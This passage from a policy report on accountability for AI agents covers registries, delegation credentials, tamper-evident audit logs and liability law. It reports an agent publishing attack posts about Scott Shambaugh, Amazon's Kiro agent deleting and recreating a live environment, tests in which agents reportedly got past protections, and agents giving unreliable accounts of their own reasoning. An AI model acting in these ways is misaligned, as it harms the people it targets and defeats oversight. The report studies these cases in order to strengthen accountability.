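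The evidence against the third explanation is good. The posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and their style differed from the deployer's. But an agent would have worked just as fast if the deployer had ordered the attack. Shambaugh has to rely largely on statements by the deployer and the agent to separate the first two explanations, so 75% may be too high.

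The deployer bears considerable responsibility in either case. If they ordered the attack, they are responsible for it in the ordinary way. If they didn't, they still gave an argumentative agent a public blog and told it not to ask before replying to people. They could easily have required it to ask before writing about a named person. Once they knew about the reaction, they could also have taken the post down, even if they hadn't foreseen it.

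The deployer escaped accountability, even though this was not a responsibility gap. They chose what to explain, and nobody could question them further or impose any consequence. In Bovens's terms, they were only volunteering information. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's identity but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

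A single case can't show how often agents do this. This one is well documented because the victim was a programmer who could investigate it and had an audience for what he found. Someone with neither advantage might never have learned that an agent was involved.

### "User error" at Amazon

When Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a failure, Amazon could not use an anonymous account to conceal its role. It had developed and deployed the agent, and it employed the engineers who used it. But the company and some of its staff disagree about what went wrong.

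In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had failed for 13 hours the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding bot, to make some changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such failures and called them "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

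Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, not AI. It said the failure affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change, and that the claim of a second AWS failure was "entirely false". Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same mistake, in this case an AI agent made it.

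Both accounts of the December failure could be true. Excessive permissions would explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Outsiders can't verify either account, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon's review is internal.

Amazon described the failure as "user error", but it then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the organisation had lacked a control it needed. The description blames whoever was using Kiro and protects the reputation of a product that Amazon wants people to adopt, which resembles a moral crumple zone. However, Amazon's statement doesn't name an engineer or mention any punishment, so there is no evidence that an individual faced consequences for the mistake.

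A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report linking AI to a series of serious failures on Amazon's shopping site, including one that lasted six hours. Amazon said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this user error too, though it admitted that its systems had let the mistake spread too far. The engineer could have checked the advice before following it, and so had more control than a person whose agent acts alone.

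Incident databases can obscure disputes like these. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. It mentions that Amazon blamed user error, but it presents "at least two outages" as fact and attributes the 13-hour one to a malfunction of Kiro. A researcher counting such entries would record two failures caused by an AI system, while Amazon would count only one and attribute it to a person.

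## Agent registries, identifiers and audit logs

People knew that Kiro was Amazon's agent, but outsiders couldn't see what permissions it had or what it had done with them. When an agent wrote an attack on Scott Shambaugh, he could read it but couldn't tell whose agent had written it. An investigator needs to know whose agent it was, what permissions it had and what it did, and each of these questions requires a different tool.

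| Question | Tool | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is this? | Agent registry | An entry that links the agent's identifier to an accountable person or organisation |
| What was it allowed to do? | Delegation credential | The agent's permissions, signed by its principal |
| What did it do? | Audit log | A record, made as events happen, of the agent's actions and their results |

A seller may know who owns an agent but not whether the owner let it spend $3,000. There may also be a log of every step of a payment even though nobody can trace the agent that made it.

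### Whose agent it is

An injured cyclist can learn almost nothing about a driver from a number plate, but the police can use it to find someone to question. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI agents, called identity binding. Someone checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity privately and release it for legal action, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators.

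A registry also needs a way to refer to each agent. A model's name is too broad, because many people may be running the model with different instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked one copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes identifying each instance, roughly one user's session with the system. The identifier could link to safety documents and past incidents, as an aircraft's tail number links to its maintenance history.

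An agent's identifier could also link to other agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and it creates hundreds of new agents, each assigned to persuade one person. If every new agent's identifier points back to the original, an investigator who finds one can find the rest. But a user can break the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

Identifiers can also be used fraudulently. An attacker might alter one in transit, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures protect against the first two, but preventing the third also requires a secure link between the identifier and what the agent sends. If that link fails, an innocent person may have to explain what a stranger's agent did. Chan and colleagues sensibly advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive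 evidence.

### What it was allowed to do

Many agents work through a browser while logged in as their user, so a website can't tell whether the user or the agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent would present an access token, a digital pass that names both the user and the agent.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work this out in more detail. They build on OpenID Connect, which lets people use an account with a company such as Google to log in to other websites. Their design uses three tokens:

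| Token | What it contains | What a seller can check |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The user's details, signed by the identity provider | Who is behind the purchase |
| Agent ID token | A unique identifier and, optionally, the agent's abilities and limitations | Which agent is placing the order |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the agent's permissions and an expiry date or a way to cancel them, signed by the user | Whether this user authorised this agent to do this |

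An agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

Permissions can be hard to write in a form that software can enforce. Software can't easily check whether an order fits a task description such as "Buy a suitable steriliser". But ordinary software can enforce a resource limit such as "Spend at most $3,000 from this account", even if someone has tricked the agent. South and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on resource limits. The user would describe these limits in plain language, a language model would turn them into formal rules, and the user would review the rules before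 they took effect.

They admit that she may miss a mistake in the translation, especially if the rules are long. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules mostly put the decisions off, which suggests another problem. But it is more reasonable to ask someone to review one set of rules than 300 actions a day.

### One purchase by two agents

Suppose a dentist's steriliser breaks. She tells her agent to buy a new one that runs on 230 volts, for at most $3,000, by Friday. Her agent hires a second agent from a purchasing firm that specialises in medical equipment. Under the arrangement that South and colleagues propose, the purchase might go like this:

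1. The dentist logs in to her identity provider, registers her agent and signs a delegation token that expires on Friday.
2. Her agent sends the request and its limits to the purchasing agent.
3. The purchasing agent replies with its interpretation of the limits: one steriliser, 230 volts, $3,000 at most. The dentist or her agent approves this.
4. The purchasing agent finds a steriliser for $2,800 and presents the credentials to the seller.
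5. The seller checks the signatures, the expiry date and the spending limit, then takes the payment.
6. The purchasing agent returns a receipt that lists what it did and what data it used.

The exchange in step 3 could prevent an expensive mistake. If the purchasing agent had misread 230 volts as 110, its reply would have shown the error before any money was spent.

Each party should log its part in the purchase. A useful record would include the time, the agent's identifier, the principal, the permission the agent relied on, the action and the result. For step 5, the seller's log might show that at 2:14 p.m. on Thursday the purchasing agent paid $2,800 for one steriliser on the dentist's behalf, under a token that allowed up to $3,000.

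### How chained hashes reveal a change

A log is weak evidence if the person who keeps it can rewrite it unnoticed. One protection is to chain the records with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Each record's hash depends on its own contents and on the previous record's hash, so changing an old record also changes the hashes that follow.

Real hashes are long, so this example uses a simplified one. It multiplies the previous record's code by 3, adds the new record's amount in hundreds of dollars and keeps the last two digits. The table starts from a code of 0 and shows what happens if someone later changes the second amount to $5,000.

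| Record | Original amount | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist authorises her agent | $3,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Her agent passes on the limit | $3,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Purchasing agent places the order | $2,800 | 88 | 48 |
| Seller takes the payment | $2,800 | 92 | 72 |

Anyone who wrote down the final code of 92 on the day can recalculate the chain, get 72 and know someone has altered the log. A forger could get around this toy rule by changing another amount to compensate, but cryptographers design real hash functions to make that impractical.

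Someone other than the log's keeper must hold a copy of the latest hash, though. If the purchasing firm has the only copy, it can change a record, recalculate every later hash and present a log that looks intact. The dentist's provider and the seller could prevent this by storing the firm's latest hash with their own records. Even then, the chain can't show that a record was false when the firm made it, or that the firm left something out from the start.

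### When one party keeps no record

Suppose the steriliser that arrives is a 110-volt model and burns out when the dentist plugs it in. Even if the purchasing firm kept no log, the other logs can still help show where the error occurred. The dentist's log shows that her agent asked for 230 volts, and the seller's log shows an order for 110. The purchasing firm is accountable for the difference, although it may be unable to explain it.

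The dentist is worse off if her own provider kept no log, because the purchasing firm can then claim that nobody mentioned the voltage, and she may be unable to prove otherwise. Passi and Singh advise that, before adopting an agent, organisations demand access to the relevant logs and clear rules on how long the supplier keeps them. A dentist renting one agent is unlikely to get such terms by herself.

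The chain may also break when one agent delegates work to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of who gave permission to whom. A seller might therefore be able to check the purchasing agent's credentials but not whether its permission came from the dentist. Ordinary access tokens don't solve this problem, because they usually work for only one service and, as Chan and colleagues point out, can't link an agent to the agent that created it.

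### What exists in 2026

Official work in the United States is at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible demonstration project. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect its actions to a human's authorisation, and how to make logs tamper-proof.

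The project would start with agents inside organisations, which control both the agents and the systems they use. For now, it leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". This is a reasonable starting point for engineers, but it excludes the agents that strangers most need to identify, including the one that attacked Shambaugh.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of them, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of AI.) NIST also began a blog series on the subject in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

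The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the official in the title, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

Other organisations are working on parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes AI projects at two bodies that set technical standards for the web and the internet, and reports less duplication between them than one might expect. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) covers efforts to verify agents and obtain human approval for their actions. The groups involved include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards.

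These projects mostly concern standards and credentials, not a public list where someone like Shambaugh could look up an agent's owner. In 2025, Chan and colleagues still considered it an open question whether such a registry should exist. A registry could be run in several ways. In South and colleagues' design, identity providers would register agents, perhaps automatically when a user creates one. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed that the companies that run agents issue the identifiers.

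Coverage could be narrow at first. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions and services that let agents contact people. Governments could require identifiers for these uses without registering every agent that does low-risk tasks, such as sorting photos.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. A disclosure duty like this is much weaker than registration, because a person who knows they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which system it is or who is responsible for it.

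### Who keeps the log, and for how long

The company that runs an agent can see all of its inputs and outputs, whereas a seller the agent buys from sees only the requests it receives. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that both keep logs. An investigator could then compare the two logs, and the company would find it hard to hide an order that the seller had recorded.

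Logs can range from brief summaries to a full record of every input and output. How detailed they should be and how long to keep them both depend on the risk. Suppose a company uses an agent to hire staff, and it is slightly biased against older applicants. Nobody may notice until someone compares several years of decisions, and by then the agent may no longer be running.

Many business customers don't want providers to keep logs of what they send to a language model, and some cloud companies promise to keep none or to delete them quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a Google option that kept logs for 72 hours. A customer with trade secrets has good reason to choose such an option, but if an applicant complained after a month, the provider's copy would be gone. The customer could keep its own log, though the applicant might trust it less.

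### Ninety messages about presidents

Even a complete log may go unread. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents, on a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

A 7,200-word log of one agent task would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A firm with 50 such tasks a day would need 25 hours of reading a day, which is no more practical than having someone approve every action. The reader might still not learn why an agent chose a particular tool or ignored a constraint, because the evidence is often scattered among plans, messages, stored memory and records of tool use.

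An investigator doesn't need to read everything, however. If the wrong steriliser arrives, she can search for that order. Better software can also help. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), the source of the trivia test, describes a tool that returns a team of agents to an earlier point, where the user can edit a message and see what changes. If the agents order the right steriliser once she restores a missing voltage, the omission probably caused the mistake. This isn't proof, because the agents might behave differently on a second run even without the edit.

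Searching logs works only if someone knows that something went wrong and what to look for. The exchange had all of Navinder Singh Sarao's orders from the day of the Flash Crash, yet the official findings did not mention him. A deployer could look for unnoticed failures by reading a few randomly chosen logs each day. If one task in 100 fails without anyone noticing, a person who reads five logs a day would find a failure about every 20 days, provided she recognised it. This would take two and a half hours a day at half an hour per log, so it makes sense only for work where hidden mistakes have serious consequences.

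Even if audits can't restore accountability above Tibebu and Shemtaga's threshold, the dentist can still use the log to explain how she got a 110-volt steriliser.

### Why agents shouldn't write their own logs

Passi and Singh call asking an agent what happened a poor substitute for reading the log, because the agent's account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The account may also be no shorter than the log. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a warning that agents can produce thousands of words of reasoning for a single action.

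*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* explains why a convincing answer from an agent shouldn't reassure anyone. A colleague's calm, detailed explanation is some evidence of what she believes or intended, but the same words from an agent may not be reliable evidence of any such state. This is a claim about evidence, so it holds whether or not agents have inner lives.

The records should therefore come from the systems around the agent. The bank's software can record the payment and the email server can record the message, whatever the agent reports. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. Outside systems can confirm an action, but for intent they can confirm only what the agent stated, not whether it was true. A tamper-proof log doesn't solve this, because it would preserve a false statement too.

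### What registration leaves open

People who want to avoid a registry often can. They can run a downloadable model on their own computer, borrow someone else's identifier or pretend that the agent is a person. Services can discourage this by limiting what unidentified agents may do. A phone company, for example, could require an identifier before giving an agent a line. But it would first have to recognise that the customer was an agent, and Chan and colleagues think the puzzles that websites use to detect bots are unreliable. Cloud companies might notice someone running thousands of agents, but they would not notice one agent running on a laptop.

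A registry entry also doesn't prove that the registered person had control. The dentist may be the registered owner of her agent even though she knows less about its behaviour than anyone else involved. If the registry lists only her, it could help put her in a moral crumple zone. A better entry would also name the company that runs the agent, the model's developer and whoever set the permissions, so that an investigator could start with the person who made the relevant decision. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching similar information to an agent's identifier.

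Registration also doesn't ensure that the owner can pay, since a company with no assets can register. Regulators require trading firms to have capital before they can trade, and a registry could similarly require proof of insurance, but that would be a separate rule.

Official-looking credentials can make people less careful. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. In one study, websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from the certificate. A registry that accepted any name and address might attract dishonest deployers for the same reason.

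### Privacy and cost

An agent that books appointments, buys medicine and answers email leaves a detailed record of its owner's life. South and colleagues warn that identity providers could track an agent across every service it uses. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers who had learned an owner's habits could try to influence that owner's agent, and that governments could force companies to reveal users' names. Identification can also deter whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

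Several design choices would reduce these risks. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, so that two services couldn't combine their records. It could also prove a single fact about its owner, such as that she is a verified adult, without revealing her name. An intermediary could hold names separately and release them only for a good reason, with an independent body deciding disputed requests. Even then, criminals might steal the intermediary's list, and a government can change the rules about who may see it. These remaining risks are a strong argument against registering agents that do little harm.

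Storing logs shouldn't cost much. At about six characters a word, the Magentic-One log would take up roughly 43 kilobytes, so a million like it would fit on an ordinary laptop. Logs with images or copies of whole files would need much more space. Protecting the logs, searching them and getting different companies to use compatible formats cost more than storage. A central system can become expensive even when every participant already has a licence and a compliance department, as happened with the Consolidated Audit Trail for US share trading.

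Identifiers may also require users to spend time authorising their agents separately with each service. People who run their own agents could be locked out if only large companies can issue identifiers that services accept. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt as a possible model for issuing identifiers to these people. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections.

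### Whether a registry would have helped Shambaugh

A voluntary registry would probably have made no difference, since the deployer of the agent that attacked Shambaugh wanted to stay anonymous. A rule that GitHub must collect an owner's identity for every agent account might have helped. GitHub could have kept the name private and passed on Shambaugh's request to shut the agent down. If he had sued, a court could have asked for the name. But the deployer could have evaded the rule by registering the account as a person's, unless GitHub noticed.

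The rule might also have made the deployer more careful, though it is hard to say how much, because they apparently didn't expect the agent to attack anyone. A credential that let the agent propose code but not publish blog posts would have prevented this attack more directly, if the blog's host had checked it.

An independent log of the deployer's messages might have settled whether the deployer ordered the attack, which a registry entry couldn't have shown. The log could also have shown who added the combative lines to the agent's personality file. The companies whose models the agent used may each have held part of this record. Even with a name from a registry, Shambaugh would have needed someone with the legal power to make the deployer and those companies hand over their records.

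## Laws that fix responsibility on people and companies

A court could have ordered the deployer of the agent that attacked Shambaugh to hand over their records, but only if someone had first brought a claim. What a claimant must prove depends on the kind of liability. The law has four main ways to hold someone responsible for an agent's actions without requiring a person to review each one: negligence, an employer's liability for employees, strict product liability and a duty to supervise.

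### One deletion under four rules

Suppose a computer repair shop with four employees keeps backups of its customers' files. It rents an agent from a software provider to tidy its storage, and the provider runs the agent on another company's model. The agent mistakes a customer's family photos for duplicates and deletes them. Her laptop has since broken, so she has no other copy, and a specialist charges her $6,000 to recover the photos.

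To win in negligence, she must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee sets out that state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care or skill. She has a good case if the shop let the agent delete files immediately, because a seven-day delay would have cost almost nothing. If the shop had a delay and a second copy, and the agent somehow got round both, she may lose. (She could also sue for breach of contract, though the shop's terms may limit what it owes her.)

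Under vicarious liability, the shop would have to pay if a technician had carelessly deleted the photos at work, even if the owner had trained and supervised him well. This rule is hard to apply directly to AI agents because it requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. A court could address this by asking whether the deletion would have been careless if a person had done it. The shop might reply that a rented agent is more like an outside contractor, and a firm usually isn't liable for a contractor's carelessness.

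Strict product liability moves the customer's claim to the companies that made the agent. She doesn't have to show that the companies were careless, but she does have to show that the agent was defective. That can be hard, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 times may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

A regulator can enforce a duty to supervise before anyone loses anything. If an inspector found that nobody at the shop had looked at the agent's work for six months, the shop could be fined even if every photo was still there. But the fine would go to the state, so the customer would need a separate claim to get her $6,000.

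| Rule | Who pays | What someone must prove | Who gains a reason to prevent the next deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The shop or the provider, if careless | A lack of reasonable care that caused the loss | Anyone a court might find careless |
| Employer's liability, extended to agents | The shop | That the deletion would have been careless if an employee had done it | The shop, when it chooses an agent and decides what to let it do |
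| Strict product liability | The provider, or the model's developer | A defect that caused the loss | The provider, which can fix the agent for all its customers |
| Duty to supervise | The shop, usually through a fine | Inadequate supervision, with or without a loss | The shop, before anything goes wrong |

### Moffatt v Air Canada

An early chatbot case shows how a tribunal can handle the first two rules. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

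Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

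This was formally a negligence case, but the tribunal found Air Canada careless without any information from the airline about how its chatbot worked. In practice, that comes close to treating the chatbot as an employee. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easier because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot. The repair shop's customer would have no such proof that the agent had done something a careful firm would have prevented.

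### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since banned the sort of argument Air Canada made. Assembly Bill 316 applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars them from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The Assembly passed the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law firm Baker Botts notes that the bill took effect on January 1, 2026.

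The law removes a defence without making anyone liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The repair shop couldn't argue in court that the agent acted by itself, but it could say that no reasonable shop would have expected the agent to mistake photos for duplicates, or that the provider should have tested it better.

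Matthias's argument therefore holds in a weaker form, because a defendant in California may still argue that it couldn't foresee what its agent did. Courts will have to decide when presenting an agent's unexpected choice as evidence about causation amounts to the banned defence.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

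The directive suits the repair shop's customer unusually well because it covers the destruction of data as well as injury and property damage, so she can claim the cost of recovering her photos. It doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so an accountant who lost client files would need another kind of claim. The shop held the photos as part of its business, but a court would probably treat them as the customer's private data.

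She must prove the defect, her loss and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

- A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her loss, was likely.

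The provider can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. If an agent fails in a way nobody has seen before, this defence could reopen the gap that strict liability is supposed to close.

The directive does little about a shop that uses a non-defective agent badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove in such cases, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement after recent incidents involving agents. One question is who should answer for harm an agent does during testing, before anyone has bought it.

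### Duties to supervise

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028.

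The Act is right to require that reviewers have competence and authority, because a reviewer who lacks either can easily end up blamed for failures they had little control over. But an agent that tidies a repair shop's storage isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop wouldn't have to appoint a reviewer.

Data protection law already covers the shop. Photos of identifiable people are personal data, which British and EU law require firms to protect against accidental loss. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate" (ICO). On October 8 the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

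Nevinson was talking about much larger organisations. The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got past protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026) notes in *AI agents* that these are enquiries and that nobody has been found in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that the way companies train models is hard to reconcile with current law, and opened a six-week call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code. The principle is clear, but a firm can't yet look up how much supervision is enough.

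According to TechRound, Britain's competition regulator has issued guidance that firms dealing with consumers should have people review an agent's performance regularly and fix problems promptly. For example, the repair shop's owner might check 20 deletions every Friday. If the agent wrongly deletes one folder in 100, she has about an 18% chance of seeing a mistake in any one week and about a 93% chance of seeing at least one over three months.

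Singapore's voluntary framework goes further by recommending approval checkpoints, which would clearly suit an irreversible deletion. The shop could legally ignore this advice, but a court deciding a negligence claim might treat the advice as evidence of what careful firms do.

These duties mostly fall on firms. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, puts the duty on the company behind a self-driving car. In finance, Britain's Senior Managers regime also makes a named individual answer for each area of a firm.

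### American proposals to move the cost

Members of Congress disagree about whether an agent's developer or its user should pay for its mistakes. The boldest current proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

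The repair shop's customer would probably count as a third party, since she has no dealings with the developer. But the Act covers frontier models, the most advanced ones, and the shop's agent may run on a less advanced one. The word "unintended" could also be a problem for Shambaugh. If the deployer of the agent that attacked him ordered the attack, somebody intended it, and the developer might not be liable. Shambaugh would then need the same evidence that he couldn't get.

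Other proposals also put more of the cost on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. It would let a deployer that had modified or misused a system ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

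A developer could try to get around such laws by signing contracts that require customers to reimburse it for any damages. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill that would void these contracts. The bill would also hold frontier developers strictly liable and let victims sue up to six years after discovering an injury.

Other bills would shield developers from liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from lawsuits as a "carrot" that lawmakers can offer in return for audits or disclosure. The RISE Act would protect developers who publish their models' specifications, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for checking what the AI produces (PYMNTS). That may work for a lawyer who reads a draft before filing it. But a doctor whose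 agent sends hundreds of messages a day probably can't check them all, so the bill seems to make the doctor a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little control over.

### Ben Green's case against oversight duties

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting such a system by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when the system fails, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose it.

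Human discretion can make a system easier to accept. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score, partly because they could disregard it, even though the company that sold the software kept its method secret. The court also required warnings about the score's limits, but a judge who can't see how a score was calculated has little basis for deciding when to disregard it.

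Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. He also wants the public or its representatives to be able to review the plan before the agency goes ahead. These requirements put the burden on the people with the most power over the system.

Defenders of oversight duties reply that a person must be available when a decision is wrong. Under EU data protection law, people can ask for human intervention and contest certain important decisions that a machine made alone. An audit log is not enough for an applicant whom an agent has rejected, because she needs a person who will listen to her and can change the result.

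Each side seems right about a different job. Green's evidence came mostly from systems that advise officials, but newer experiments on people who approve agents' actions support him. A named person is poorly suited to approving actions in advance. She can correct a mistake much more easily after someone complains, because she then knows where to look.

However, she does need the power to correct it. After Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal to get his money. At the repair shop, putting a technician's name on every deletion would mainly give the owner someone to blame. Naming the owner herself would be more useful, since she can pay for the recovery and stop the agent from deleting anything else.

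### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability looks attractive if the law shouldn't depend on a person catching each mistake, and it can apply to deployers as well as manufacturers. Critics raise three main problems with it.

First, the firm may not have the money. If the agent had deleted the only copies of 400 customers' files, at $6,000 per customer, the shop would owe $2.4 million. A shop with $50,000 in assets would go bankrupt, and most of the customers' losses would go unpaid. Such a shop also has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the $50,000 it can lose.

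Lawmakers could require deployers to carry insurance, as they do for drivers, at least for uses that can do serious damage. Suppose 2,000 similar shops each have a 1 in 500 chance of a $6,000 claim each year. The expected annual cost is $12 per shop, before the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer could charge less to shops that delay deletions for a week, which would restore some of the incentive to take care.

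That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but the shops may all rent the same agent. One faulty update could produce 2,000 claims in a night, or $12 million, compared with the $24,000 expected for the whole year. Insurers have noticed this risk, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Compulsory insurance won't help much if nobody will sell it, so governments might have to cap the claims or cover the largest losses themselves.

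Shared liability is another way to protect victims when a company is insolvent. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them. The one that pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others. So if the agent's provider goes bankrupt and the model's developer is also liable, the victim can recover everything from the developer. A careful developer wouldn't have to pay for damage caused by the shop's bad settings.

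The second objection is that nobody may be able to tell what went wrong. The deletion might have come from the shop's instructions, the provider's software or the developer's model, but it probably came from some combination of them. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how hard it is to divide liability among the many parties behind an AI system. The EU's presumptions are one answer. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would similarly let a court infer a design defect in some cases.

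Presumptions will sometimes make the wrong company pay, but that seems better than leaving the loss with the customer, who had no control over the agent and has none of the records. Presumptions also give companies a reason to keep good logs, which are the best way to show that someone else was at fault.

The third objection is that strict liability may discourage firms from using agents that are safer than people. Suppose the shop handles 5,000 folders a year:

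| | Technicians | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions | 5 | 2 |
| Deletions the shop must pay for | 1, where a customer can prove carelessness | 2, because liability is strict |
| Cost to the shop | $6,000 | $12,000 |

The agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes but costs the shop twice as much in claims. The bias in the table remains even if the agent saves more in wages than it costs in claims, as useful agents often do. It also remains if we accept the usual argument that firms should pay for the harm their activities cause. Insurance doesn't remove it either, because premiums would reflect the same costs. Lawmakers could remove it by making the shop pay for every wrong deletion, whether a person or an agent made it.

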